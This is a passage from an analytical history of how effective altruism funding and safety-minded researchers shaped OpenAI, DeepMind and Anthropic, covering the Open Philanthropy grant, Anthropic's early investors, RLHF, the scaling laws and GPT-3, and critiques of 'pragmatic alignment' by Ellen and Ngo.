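### The comparison with Leo Szilard

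In 1933, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realised that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible and could be used in a bomb. He patented the idea the next year, kept it quiet and later urged other physicists not to publish related work. He pressed the US government to build a bomb only when he feared that Germany was already building one. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the effective altruist blogger henryaj argues that people who feared AI skipped Szilard's first plan, secrecy, and went straight to his second, building the technology before a rival could. henryaj writes that Szilard at least had a rival to fear, while it isn't obvious that anyone else wanted to spend millions of dollars training language models.

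That point seems fair about language models but weaker about OpenAI's founding. By 2015, Google already owned DeepMind, whose declared aim was AGI, so Altman and Musk had a rival. They may have exaggerated the threat, as Szilard did with the German atomic bomb. Germany never came close to building one, and DeepMind did not build AGI in the two or three years that Musk worried about, although an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen.

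Secrecy was a more practical option for Szilard than for Yudkowsky and Bostrom. He had a specific physical mechanism to hide, and only a small number of physicists could have used it. Even so, he failed to keep it secret in 1939, when Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published its results against his wishes. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had an argument about the future rather than a recipe for AGI, and they couldn't recruit people to work on safety without telling them why. They could perhaps have put less emphasis on how powerful AGI would be, or held fewer conferences with investors. Szilard's first plan, secrecy, is much better suited to technical discoveries, such as how to make language models more capable, because researchers can keep such results to themselves.

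### Whether the founders needed the warnings

The rival explanation is that AI had started to work, and that ambitious people would have rushed into it even without Yudkowsky and Bostrom. In 2012, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and two students, one of them Sutskever, published a neural network that recognised objects with surprising accuracy. They had trained it on two graphics chips in a bedroom, according to R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026). Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind then bid for the three researchers, and Google won with $44 million. Within months, Google and Facebook were trying to buy DeepMind.

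Effective altruism had little to do with Google's work on AI. Larry Page thought fears about AI were overblown, and he gave his head of engineering a nearly unlimited budget to hire AI experts. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind every GPT model. Large companies were clearly going to spend heavily on AI regardless of what people wrote on LessWrong.

But this explanation doesn't work for DeepMind, which started two years before Hinton's result. A LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book about Hassabis, says that Thiel backed DeepMind in 2010 partly because the idea was so unfashionable. By late 2012 he had stopped investing because it was too expensive and mainstream. The introduction therefore came when it was most useful. Without it, Hassabis might have found another backer in a few months or had to wait until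 about 2012, when investors became interested. That wait would have delayed DeepMind by roughly two years, but the whole field by much less, since Hinton's team didn't depend on DeepMind.

The rival explanation fits OpenAI better. By 2015, AI was fashionable, and Altman and Musk had many reasons to start a laboratory, as well as the money and contacts to do it. Both were also drawn to enormous projects, and might have started one even if they had never read Bostrom. But commercial interest doesn't explain well why they chose a nonprofit, or why their emails dwell on dictatorship. The warnings probably influenced what kind of laboratory they started, and who joined it, more than whether they entered the field.

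The letters can't show what the founders would have done without the warnings, because nobody wrote that down. Musk's emails repeatedly mention DeepMind, so if Yudkowsky's introduction sped up DeepMind's development, it may also have indirectly helped prompt OpenAI's founding. But Altman's first email named Google, which already had its own AI laboratory and had hired Hinton's team before it bought DeepMind.

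## What the grants and investments bought

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, announced its first grant to OpenAI, which had been running for fifteen months. The grant gave OpenAI $30 million, at $10 million a year, to spend as it liked. As part of the deal, Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board.

### Why Open Philanthropy paid

Open Philanthropy was openly buying influence. In its published reasons for the grant, Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. Karnofsky and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, close study of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

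Open Philanthropy wanted a close relationship with an organisation in industry that had top researchers, was advancing the field, and was explicitly trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society profoundly. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best, with Vicarious, a more secretive start-up, as a possible third. It expected such organisations to give safety researchers a good place to work and to make safety research respectable.

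Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was much larger than its other AI safety grants. It explained that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would fairly likely be "an extraordinarily important organization", with far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. This was an excellent forecast, but speeding up such an important organization could be dangerous, and Open Philanthropy didn't discuss this danger in its published reasons. It said it couldn't convey its full thinking, so it may have considered the problem privately.

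Years later, a defender of the grant argued on LessWrong that its purpose had never been to make OpenAI go faster. Another user replied by quoting the announcement, in which Open Philanthropy described general support for OpenAI as "likely beneficial on its own". The defender was right about the main purpose, but Open Philanthropy evidently saw extra money for OpenAI as a small benefit rather than a drawback.

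Open Philanthropy could have made a narrower grant. OpenAI had first approached it about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed general support and a board seat instead. Restricting the money to safety might not have changed much, since OpenAI could have moved its other funds to capabilities, but it would have made the purpose clearer to the people who later took the grant as an endorsement.

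### The personal ties

Two of OpenAI's researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. Both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this in the announcement.

It also wrote that its view of OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading organisations was based "in large part" on its technical advisers' opinions. It didn't say which advisers it had asked. If they included Amodei and Christiano, OpenAI employees helped decide that OpenAI was worth funding.

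They would have been correct about OpenAI's importance, so the conflict of interest did no obvious damage there. It matters more for the claim that OpenAI's leaders were "highly value-aligned" with Open Philanthropy, because friends and housemates are badly placed to judge each other's character. Even Brockman and Sutskever, who worked with Altman every day, had doubts about his motives later that year.

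### What the seat delivered, and the missing review

OpenAI's tax filings list Karnofsky as an unpaid director every year from 2017 to 2021, so he stayed on the board after the grant ended. The 2017 filing names at least five directors, so he had a say in the board's decisions but was far from controlling them. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, wrote on the EA Forum that Karnofsky was "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging the other leaders to spend time on them.

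Moskovitz wasn't sure what he could legally share, and added that it is hard to establish what any one director changes. Another Forum user recalled an Open Philanthropy employee saying that Karnofsky's board seat had led to improvements, but that a confidentiality agreement prevented the employee from describing them. Secondhand reports of unnamed improvements deserve very little weight. Directors linked to the movement did not openly use their power until November 2023, long after Karnofsky had left.

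Open Philanthropy planned to review its partnership with OpenAI informally each year and more deeply at the end of the three years, before any renewal. It would ask whether OpenAI was "a significant positive force" for reducing AI risks, or whether the partnership was at least helping it become one.

Open Philanthropy seems never to have published its review of the OpenAI grant. An EA Forum user searched for the review without success, and nobody who replied could point to one. The user noticed that Open Philanthropy had made no further grants to OpenAI and guessed that it had reached an unfavourable verdict. Someone suggested in reply that OpenAI no longer needed charity because in 2019 it had set up a capped-profit company that could raise money from investors. That is enough to explain why the grants stopped, but not why Open Philanthropy didn't publish what it had learned. A review from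 2020 would be unusually valuable now because it would have been written before ChatGPT or Anthropic existed.

### How much of OpenAI's budget the grant covered

Thirty million dollars is a trivial sum for an AI company today, but OpenAI was small in 2017. A critic on LessWrong tried to estimate its size using a Wikipedia figure that OpenAI spent $7.9 million, a quarter of its expenses, on cloud computing that year. That would put total expenses at about $32 million, and a $10 million payment would cover nearly a third of them.

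The tax filings roughly confirm this. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a page that collects them, lists expenses of $28.7 million for 2017, so $10 million was 35% of the total. Expenses rose to $51.5 million in 2018, when the same payment would have covered only 19%. In 2019, most of the work moved to the new company, so the nonprofit's accounts were no longer a useful guide to the whole budget. The full grant was about a quarter of the $116.7 million in contributions that the nonprofit reported for the three years together.

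These shares are based on the assumption that Open Philanthropy paid on schedule, and it may not have. OpenAI's *Schedule O*, an attachment to its 2018 tax return, records that a donor pledged $20 million in 2017 and paid it in 2018. OpenAI didn't name the donor, but $20 million is exactly what would have been left of the grant after one payment of $10 million. If the donor was Open Philanthropy, it paid for almost 40% of OpenAI's expenses in 2018. The donor could just as easily have been another rich supporter, since people tend to give in round numbers.

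The filings also show that OpenAI had little in reserve. It ended 2017 with net assets of $7.1 million. Without that year's $10 million payment from Open Philanthropy, the same spending would have left it with net assets almost $3 million below zero. It would then have had to find other money fairly quickly or cut its spending. Open Philanthropy was comfortable with its share of the funding because OpenAI had "significant sources of revenue" elsewhere, but OpenAI was spending that revenue too.

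### Hoffman's objection

At least one person, the blogger Ben Hoffman, objected right away. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017), he asked how people worried about AI had ended up spending money "on the thing most likely to make that exact problem worse". Hoffman is close to the rationalist community and is a former housemate of Christiano.

He considered two possibilities. If OpenAI's research was leading towards superintelligence, its existence made a race with DeepMind more likely. DeepMind had been comfortably ahead and could have stopped to check its work before doing anything dangerous. With a credible rival close behind, it would be tempted to skip steps, however careful it had been before. OpenAI would also help others join the race by publishing its results, and some of them might not care about safety at all. The point about DeepMind's lead matches the racing model of Armstrong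 and colleagues.

Hoffman thought it more likely that the research was not leading towards superintelligence, in which case OpenAI was a distraction. The grant was bigger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to four organisations that worked on AI risk combined, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute. It also took up much of the time Karnofsky had for AI safety. And because OpenAI would dominate the field's public image, people who wanted to work on the problem might go there and never find the groups working on long-run alignment.

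The replies under his post were mostly about the race. Several readers said he misunderstood the state of the field, because Google Brain, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all had serious AI laboratories before OpenAI existed. Andrew Schreiber agreed that an arms race was coming but thought OpenAI's contribution to it was tiny compared with that of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. AlphaGo had beaten the Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one and then won all 60 games in a series against other professionals. Schreiber argued that governments in Asia would not let DeepMind humiliate them again. Others pointed out that OpenAI was less open in practice than its name suggested, and that researchers take safety more seriously when the group raising it also does impressive technical work.

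In 2017 the critics of Hoffman's race argument probably had the stronger case, because half a dozen laboratories were already competing and one more wouldn't change much. The argument looks much stronger after GPT-3 and ChatGPT, when everyone else was trying to catch up with OpenAI. So Hoffman described the more dangerous possibility well, but acted as though the less dangerous one would happen.

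Nearly everything he wrote about racing is an argument against OpenAI's existence, but OpenAI already existed when it received the grant. To blame Open Philanthropy for the race, a critic has to show that OpenAI would have been weaker or slower without the grant.

### Whether OpenAI would have been slower without it

After looking at messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, Moskovitz put the chance that OpenAI wouldn't have started up without the grant at "effectively 0%". He thought OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so would have held its 2019 fundraising and created its for-profit company earlier. He also thought the original donors might have given more. He was "quite skeptical" that the grant had added to acceleration and even hoped that it had slowed things down.

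One Forum user replied that Moskovitz was answering the wrong question, because serious critics imagine a world in which OpenAI had less money or had to accept a worse deal, not one without OpenAI. The user also found it odd that OpenAI would give up a valuable board seat if it had cheaper ways to raise money. Moskovitz answered that young organisations routinely give seats to their main backers, and he remembered Altman's attitude as "we'd love to have you. no worries if not."

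Moskovitz's testimony is useful because he was there, but he was defending his own spending and relying partly on his memory of someone else's mood. He noted that OpenAI's original funders, including Musk, had in theory promised up to $1 billion, which it could have drawn on if necessary. The tax filings weaken this point, because the nonprofit had reported only $130.5 million in contributions by the end of 2019, including Open Philanthropy's. Musk left the board in February 2018. OpenAI might have got more if it had pressed its funders harder, but it did not already have the promised billion.

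A different Forum user argued that frontier research is too unpredictable to assume that investors would have arrived in time. The user compared it to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing the winning ball, a model impressive enough to attract large investors. More funding buys more draws, and a laboratory that runs out of money after a string of failures may abandon an idea that was one experiment away from working.

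The user didn't calculate the size of the effect, but it can be estimated with those made-up numbers. The chance of at least one win in n draws is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. OpenAI's other donors gave about $100 million by the end of 2019, enough for 100 draws and a 63% chance of winning. Open Philanthropy's $30 million raises the number of draws to 130 and the chance to 73%. But if OpenAI could have raised $1 billion, it was almost certain to win anyway, and the grant would have added about a thousandth of a percentage point. The user accepted that the increase must be small if OpenAI had access to much more money.

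Moskovitz thought the analogy was bad. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, which was a pure research laboratory for most of its history, and had watched it raise money many times. In his experience, raising money took someone who got excited about the story and some smaller milestones along the way. He thought OpenAI needed to raise another $30 million, at any valuation, to survive, rather than produce a breakthrough worth $1 billion.

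He seems right about that. OpenAI had famous founders and excellent researchers, so $30 million would not have been hard to raise. The urn also exaggerates the effect of money because about half of OpenAI's spending in 2017 went on salaries, and researchers learn from failed experiments instead of drawing blindly again. The grant may still have affected OpenAI's speed, because raising money takes time, and a laboratory with almost no reserves might have hired more slowly or rented fewer computers while it looked for funding.

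Moskovitz's hope that the grant slowed OpenAI down is less plausible. Investors in 2017 or 2018 would have had to give a for-profit OpenAI more than the donors gave the nonprofit. That could have happened, but OpenAI hadn't yet announced GPT-2, and an earlier fundraising round would probably have raised much less than the $1 billion Microsoft invested in 2019. The grant most likely caused a small acceleration, and the tax filings don't allow a more precise estimate.

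### The view that it was Open Philanthropy's best grant

Before the board crisis of 2023, one Forum user called the grant "quite likely the best" that Open Philanthropy had ever made. The user reasoned that $30 million was a low price for influence over a company that became one of the world's most important, and believed this influence had made OpenAI pay more attention to alignment. Karnofsky has been more reserved about the grant.

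Another user objected that the grant could have done net harm if it had sped up the race by even 0.001%. The admirer replied that 0.001% more speed for 5% more focus on alignment would be an "amazingly good trade", but conceded that the acceleration was probably far more than 0.001%. Neither user had measured either effect. The argument for the grant depends almost entirely on the 5% figure, and the evidence for that is Moskovitz's short description of Karnofsky's role and a rumour about confidential improvements.

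The same admirer thought the main danger was that the grant signalled to effective altruists that OpenAI was a good place to work. Many of them went to work there. The admirer considered their labour far more important than the money and, on balance, welcomed it. A LessWrong critic complained that the same endorsement had helped OpenAI look safer than it was. The critic also listed what else the money could have bought, such as roughly a decade of funding for an organisation the size of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2017. But Open Philanthropy wasn't short of money, so the grant didn't necessarily take funding away from other groups.

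### Anthropic's first investors

The movement's money mattered more at Anthropic. In May 2021, a few months after its founding, the company announced its first large round, $124 million led by Jaan Tallinn (Anthropic, 2021). The other investors included Moskovitz, the investor James McClave, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and a foundation called the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Anthropic said it would use the money for "computationally-intensive research" on large AI systems that people could steer and understand.

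In April 2022, Anthropic announced its next round, $580 million led by Sam Bankman-Fried. The other named investors were Caroline Ellison (who ran FTX's sister company Alameda Research), the FTX executive Nishad Singh, McClave, Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Anthropic raised more than $14 million for each of its about 40 employees. The company planned to spend the money on "large-scale experimental infrastructure" for studying the safety of very large models.

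Bankman-Fried had invested $500 million in Anthropic in late 2021 for a 13.5% stake, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026). At that price, Anthropic was worth about $3.7 billion. If all of his money went into the second round, it made up 86% of that round and 71% of the $704 million Anthropic raised in both rounds. The movement's contacts and ideas helped bring about the investment. Mutual acquaintances had introduced him to Dario Amodei shortly after Amodei left OpenAI, and the two shared a concern about the risks of powerful AI.

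Anthropic didn't mention board seats or voting rights in either announcement. FTX held any such rights only briefly. The exchange collapsed in November 2022 with $8 billion missing from its customers' accounts, and its bankruptcy administrators sold the Anthropic shares in 2024 to help repay those customers. Grigera Naón reports that Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried once worked, paid $1.34 billion for shares, but also names the Ford Foundation and a fund linked to Abu Dhabi as buyers.

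Later investors invested far more. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), and the first two rounds supplied about half of one percent of that. Google alone bought about $10 billion of shares at the November listing (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), fourteen times the two early rounds combined. Its purchase was less than 1% of the company, which was worth $1.27 trillion at the end of its first day of trading (Cameron 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*).

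None of this money bought much control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can choose most of the directors. Amazon and Google are expected to own 14.7% and 13.7% of the stock after the listing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026), but they hold mainly non-voting shares.

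| Date | Sum | Giver | Recipient | Control obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | $30 million over three years | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | One board seat and joint oversight of safety and governance |
| May 2021 | $124 million | Tallinn (lead), Moskovitz, McClave, Schmidt, Center for Emerging Risk Research and others | Anthropic | None announced |
| Late 2021 to April 2022 | $580 million, apparently including $500 million from Bankman-Fried | Bankman-Fried (lead), Ellison, Singh, McClave, Tallinn, Center for Emerging Risk Research | Anthropic | None announced; Bankman-Fried's 13.5% stake went to other buyers in 2024 |
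| 2023 onwards | Billions of dollars | Amazon | Anthropic | About 14.7% of the stock, generally without votes |
| November 2026 | About $10 billion | Google | Anthropic | Part of a total holding of about 13.7%, generally without votes |

The movement has power at Anthropic through Dario Amodei, but his power comes from being a founder. The investments from Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried mostly gave Anthropic the chance to exist as a serious competitor.

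### Whether Anthropic could have found the money elsewhere

Even half of one percent can matter, because a company that fails in its first two years never reaches its later investors. In the second round, every named investor either came from Bankman-Fried's companies or had already invested in the first. Anthropic named no venture capital firms or technology companies. This suggests that few others were willing to pay so much for a share of a little-known laboratory a year before ChatGPT.

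It could also mean that Anthropic was choosy about its investors. Amodei said in 2021 that he was thrilled to have "investors that support us in this mission", and having just left OpenAI over a dispute with its management, he may well have preferred backers who shared his worries. In that case, Anthropic may have had other offers, and Bankman-Fried's money changed less than it seems. Schmidt's investment shows that at least one wealthy person from outside the movement was interested, though he did not join the second round.

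Without the $500 million, Anthropic would have had about $204 million from its first two rounds. That was enough to study large models, but probably not to keep up with OpenAI for long. The company might then have waited roughly a year to raise more, until after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when the biggest technology companies were eager to invest in AI. Anthropic could have spent that year on smaller experiments, or its founders could have accepted money from a large company on worse terms.

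Delaying Anthropic by a year wouldn't have delayed AI by a year, since OpenAI and Google would have carried on. The money had a larger effect on the race between AI companies. The investors were also paying for a particular team. The announcement of the first funding round lists the founders' earlier work, including GPT-3 and research on AI safety.

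## What safety-minded researchers built and published at OpenAI

Anthropic's founders did some of their most influential work at OpenAI, before anyone invested in them. Between 2017 and 2020, they and other safety-minded researchers there helped create the training method behind ChatGPT and the language models it was built on. Many critics think this work sped up AI far more than any grant did.

### Learning from human judgments

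Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, introduced the method now known as RLHF. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and learns from a numerical reward, such as the score in a video game. But nobody knows how to write a formula that rewards a robot for scrambling an egg well, and a bad formula might reward it for something else entirely. People can still recognise a well-scrambled egg, so the method uses their judgments instead:

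1. The system acts, and a person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long.
2. The person picks the better clip.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score.
4. The system practises getting high scores from the reward model, which produces new clips to compare.

If the reward model gives clip A a total score of a and clip B a total of b, it predicts that a person will choose A with probability

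eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

A lead of one point means a 73% chance of being chosen, and a lead of three points means 95%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. Chess ratings work similarly.

The reward model then scores the systems' behavior, so the method needs little human labor. People judged less than 1% of that behavior, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

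Two of the six authors, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, were advising Open Philanthropy at the time. Three others, including Shane Legg, worked at DeepMind, so both companies had the method from the start. Remmelt Ellen argues that this was capabilities research, quoting the abstract's description of solving complex tasks efficiently. That seems unfair, because the introduction cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and presents the work as a step towards giving AI systems the goals we actually have. But the introduction also says that better ways to specify goals could "increase the reach of machine learning more broadly", so the authors evidently knew that their method would make AI more useful.

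The two purposes are hard to separate with language models. A model that has only learned to predict internet text may respond to a question with five more questions, since lists of questions are common online. When RLHF is applied to language models, people compare pairs of answers instead of pairs of clips, and the model learns to give answers they like. The resulting system does more of what people want, which is useful to both alignment researchers and customers.

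OpenAI found that its evaluators preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained with RLHF, to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times larger. The comparison probably overstates InstructGPT's advantage, because the model was trained on the preferences of OpenAI's own evaluators. Richard Ngo, a researcher who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, cites the result in *What just happened?*, a critical history of alignment research published in August 2026.

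Christiano has said he worked on RLHF because he thought researchers needed a working basic solution before they could tackle harder problems. The more ambitious methods he had in mind for supervising AI systems too capable for people to judge unaided would also have to learn from expensive human feedback. In mid-2017 he tried a version on an early language model with help from his colleague Alec Radford, but the results weren't good enough to pursue. OpenAI finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019, under the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving.

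### Why OpenAI made GPT-2 bigger

The first GPT model, in 2018, was mainly the work of Radford and Ilya Sutskever and attracted little attention. The journalist Karen Hao writes in *Empire of AI* that Amodei came to see the model as the way to take RLHF beyond simulated backflips. He told her in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". GPT-1 was too weak for that. Radford collected more text while Amodei and other safety researchers trained larger and larger models, producing GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters.

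Irving recalls similar reasoning in Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*. He says the team struggled to get language models to follow instructions, so it decided to "just make the language models stronger". Mallaby lists Christiano as another supporter of aggressive scaling, but Christiano told Ngo that he hadn't supported scaling up GPT-2. So the safety researchers didn't all agree, though nobody seems to have objected in public.

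OpenAI worried that people would misuse GPT-2, so it delayed the full release by about nine months. But it had already published a description of its methods, which the programmer Connor Leahy used to train his own version.

GPT-2 also helped OpenAI raise money. According to Hao, Bill Gates was the last important sceptic at Microsoft about investing in OpenAI. Its game-playing and robotics hadn't impressed him, and he wanted an AI that could read books and answer questions about them. In April 2019, some of OpenAI's researchers flew to Seattle and showed him an enlarged GPT-2, which could summarise a little and more or less answer questions. This was just enough to persuade him, and Microsoft invested $1 billion a few months later. Ellen argues that without GPT-2, Microsoft might not have invested, leaving OpenAI without the computers for GPT-3. But Microsoft's other executives already favoured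 the deal, so it might have gone ahead anyway, perhaps later or for less money.

### The scaling laws

In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, showed that the gains from making language models bigger were surprisingly regular. They measured each model's loss, a number that shows how badly it predicts the next piece of text. For a model with N parameters and plenty of training data, they found

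loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Doubling the number of parameters therefore cuts the loss by about 5%. Similar formulas apply to the amount of data and computing power, and some of the trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. The details of a model's design hardly mattered by comparison.

A laboratory could now estimate a 5% improvement before spending the money. The largest models in the study had 1.5 billion parameters. If the formula continued to hold, a model with 175 billion would have a loss about 30% lower. According to the paper, a laboratory with ten times the computing power should make its model about five times bigger and use less than twice as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits this conclusion with leading to very large models such as GPT-3.

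Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led the research, and Amodei "provided guidance throughout the project". All three later co-founded Anthropic with Tom Brown, another of the ten authors. Amodei had the clearest ties to effective altruism of the group. The paper fits poorly with his stated wish to keep OpenAI ahead while it worked on safety, because every competitor could learn from it that scaling worked. Ellen compares it to publishing research on how to scale up nuclear fission.

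Ngo originally went further and wrote that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back even a paper this likely to speed up AI. He retracted this after LessWrong users pointed out that OpenAI had kept the results to itself for about six months. One of them had also heard from an unnamed "well-placed" source that Amodei opposed publishing at all. Ngo still found it odd that a paper would appear against the team leader's wishes. Even so, the delay shows that someone at OpenAI thought about the danger of publishing.

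### 10,000 chips for one model

By then, OpenAI was preparing GPT-3. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips, the best available for training AI. Hao reports that Amodei wanted to use all of them at once on a single language model. Researchers had previously considered a few dozen chips a lot, and doctoral students at MIT and Stanford felt lucky to have ten.

Many people at OpenAI doubted it would work. Others thought scaling up gradually would be more scientific and predictable. Amodei insisted, and the other leaders backed him for their own reasons. Sutskever wanted to test his belief in scaling, Greg Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman wanted to make the most ambitious attempt possible.

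Amodei argued that OpenAI should build the model as fast as possible but not release it immediately. If OpenAI was far enough ahead, it would have time to make its models safe before anyone else caught up. Ngo understands that Amodei also wanted a lead over China. The plan made some sense, because a bigger lead allows more precautions in the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues. But it only works if the leader keeps its methods private and uses the time to make its models safe.

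OpenAI did neither. It described GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), with Brown as first author, and opened the model to outside developers in June 2020. The paper compared eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Ellen thinks the paper reads like the start of a recipe. Altman, not Amodei, seems to have been responsible for the quick commercial release, and Amodei apparently felt Altman had misled him about it. Amodei's plan wrongly relied on Altman's patience.

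After seeing a few examples, GPT-3 could do tasks that nobody had trained it for, which GPT-2 mostly could not. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) reports that average results on 42 tests rose steadily with the size of the model. On some tests, GPT-3 beat systems designed for the task. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) calls GPT-2 and GPT-3 "functionally similar" and records that people at a discussion of GPT-3 found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from scaling. Several of them expected even larger models to keep improving.

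### How rivals reacted

Hao's account of the other companies suggests that GPT-3 persuaded researchers, while ChatGPT persuaded the people who controlled the money.

| Company | After GPT-3 | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Jeff Dean, the head of research, urged his division to pool its computing power for one giant model, but executives didn't act on it | Executives declared a "code red" |
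| DeepMind | Put more resources into language models | Google merged it with Google Brain to build Gemini |
| Meta | Researchers asked for more computing power, and leaders refused | Mark Zuckerberg put the whole company's weight behind catching up |
| Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu | Added large models to their other projects | Chinese companies and investors began to fund huge models eagerly |

DeepMind started building large language models early partly because of Irving, a safety researcher who left OpenAI for DeepMind in October 2019, before GPT-3 came out. According to Ngo, who was there, DeepMind's leaders believed that an AI would have to learn in something like a physical world, and they paid little attention to GPT-1 or GPT-2. Irving brought with him an argument he had written at OpenAI, "Language Is Enough", and urged his new colleagues to do better. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started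 Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving thus helped shorten OpenAI's lead, which Amodei may have hoped would be long.

Safety researchers also worked on ChatGPT's direct predecessor, WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could browse the internet. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". John Schulman, who led WebGPT, argued that a model that can look things up will be more honest, and several alignment researchers joined for that reason. Leo Gao, who worked at OpenAI at the time, remembers telling everyone involved that this was obviously a bad argument.

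Christiano thinks RLHF had little to do with ChatGPT's success. He credits the product's ease of use and the fact that most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thinks ordinary training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well. Oliver Habryka disagrees, and argues that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Habryka probably overstates this, since OpenAI had also improved the underlying model and built a much simpler way to use it. But Demis Hassabis, who had expected the method to fail when Irving's team tried it at DeepMind, said afterwards that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." His opinion deserves a lot of weight because he had run a rival effort and had no reason to exaggerate the importance of a technique he had doubted.

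### Ellen's charge and Ngo's history

Ellen calls Amodei and his colleagues "moderate accelerationists" who repeatedly chose to speed up AI and gave weak safety reasons for it. Their main reasons were that progress was inevitable, so someone else would soon scale language models if they didn't; that getting ahead would give them time to make the models safe; and that using up spare computing power early would prevent a sudden jump in capabilities later.

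Ellen relies heavily on Hao's evidence about rivals to answer the claim of inevitability. Google invented the transformer but didn't scale it up aggressively, even after GPT-3. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for a technology without a clear idea of what it would be for. On model safety, Ellen thinks RLHF fixed mostly superficial problems.

Ellen also thinks the safety label itself did harm. If people at Meta with no interest in safety had scaled up GPT, the safety community would have recognised the work as reckless and opposed it. But trusted friends were doing it, so many people hesitated. Ellen contrasts them with Timnit Gebru, whom Google forced out over a 2021 paper she co-wrote on how big language models should be allowed to get.

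Ellen admits that this case is one-sided and that Sutskever officially directed the scaling. The case also depends on the assumption that nothing the researchers learned about safety was worth much. A reader who thinks RLHF was real progress will judge the same facts much less harshly.

Ngo's history covers more people and is harder to dismiss as an outsider's complaint. He calls his subject "pragmatic alignment". He means a community that accepted almost any argument that a project would make AGI go better, and almost never challenged people who misused such arguments. In his view, this allowed alignment researchers to push the frontier forward at all three leading companies:

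- At OpenAI, they scaled up GPT-2 and GPT-3, developed RLHF and worked on WebGPT.
- At DeepMind, Irving helped start Gopher and then led Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. DeepMind presented Sparrow as alignment research, and it later proved important for Gemini.
- At Anthropic, the first paper described training a general-purpose assistant as a way to "tackle alignment directly". Ngo points out that Anthropic had to build the assistant before it could align it.

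This history weakens the excuse that someone else would have done it. In 2022, the three groups with such chatbots all included researchers who said they cared about alignment, and each could cite the others as the reason not to stop. If Irving hadn't gone to DeepMind and Amodei's group hadn't started Anthropic, OpenAI would have had fewer close rivals in chatbots.

Ngo thinks nobody can reliably work out whether speeding up AI was bad for the world. He complains that people who ended up doing the opposite of what they intended, which he calls "pessimization", have mostly failed to examine why. He includes himself, and says that fear of alienating OpenAI once led him to vote down a post critical of the community's closeness to the company.

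Sam Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic on supervising advanced AI, replied to Ngo at length. Marks accepts that many of Ngo's examples did speed up AI, but says this was bound to happen because many of the most obvious faults in AI products are alignment problems, and fixing them makes the products better. He also thinks Ngo is wrong to criticise people for starting with a simple method like RLHF. Without one to compare against, researchers can't tell whether a more complicated method adds anything. Marks wants the benefits counted as carefully as the harms.

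A commenter on Ngo's post pointed out that Yudkowsky, a critic of OpenAI, had at the time praised its follow-up paper on using RLHF to summarise text. Yudkowsky liked that the researchers had expected the method to break down if they pushed it too hard, and had measured when it did. Ngo replied that this moved him somewhat towards thinking that RLHF was a reasonable bet that turned out badly.

### How much of this depended on safety researchers

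Defenders of the researchers can fairly say that language models didn't come from the safety community. Radford and Sutskever started the GPT series because they thought it would work. Its basic method, generative pretraining, teaches a model to predict text and didn't come from alignment research. Google developed the transformer and published BERT, a language model whose success in 2018 set off what *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) calls a "gold rush" of ever larger models. Google had also built T5, with 11 billion parameters, before GPT-3 appeared.

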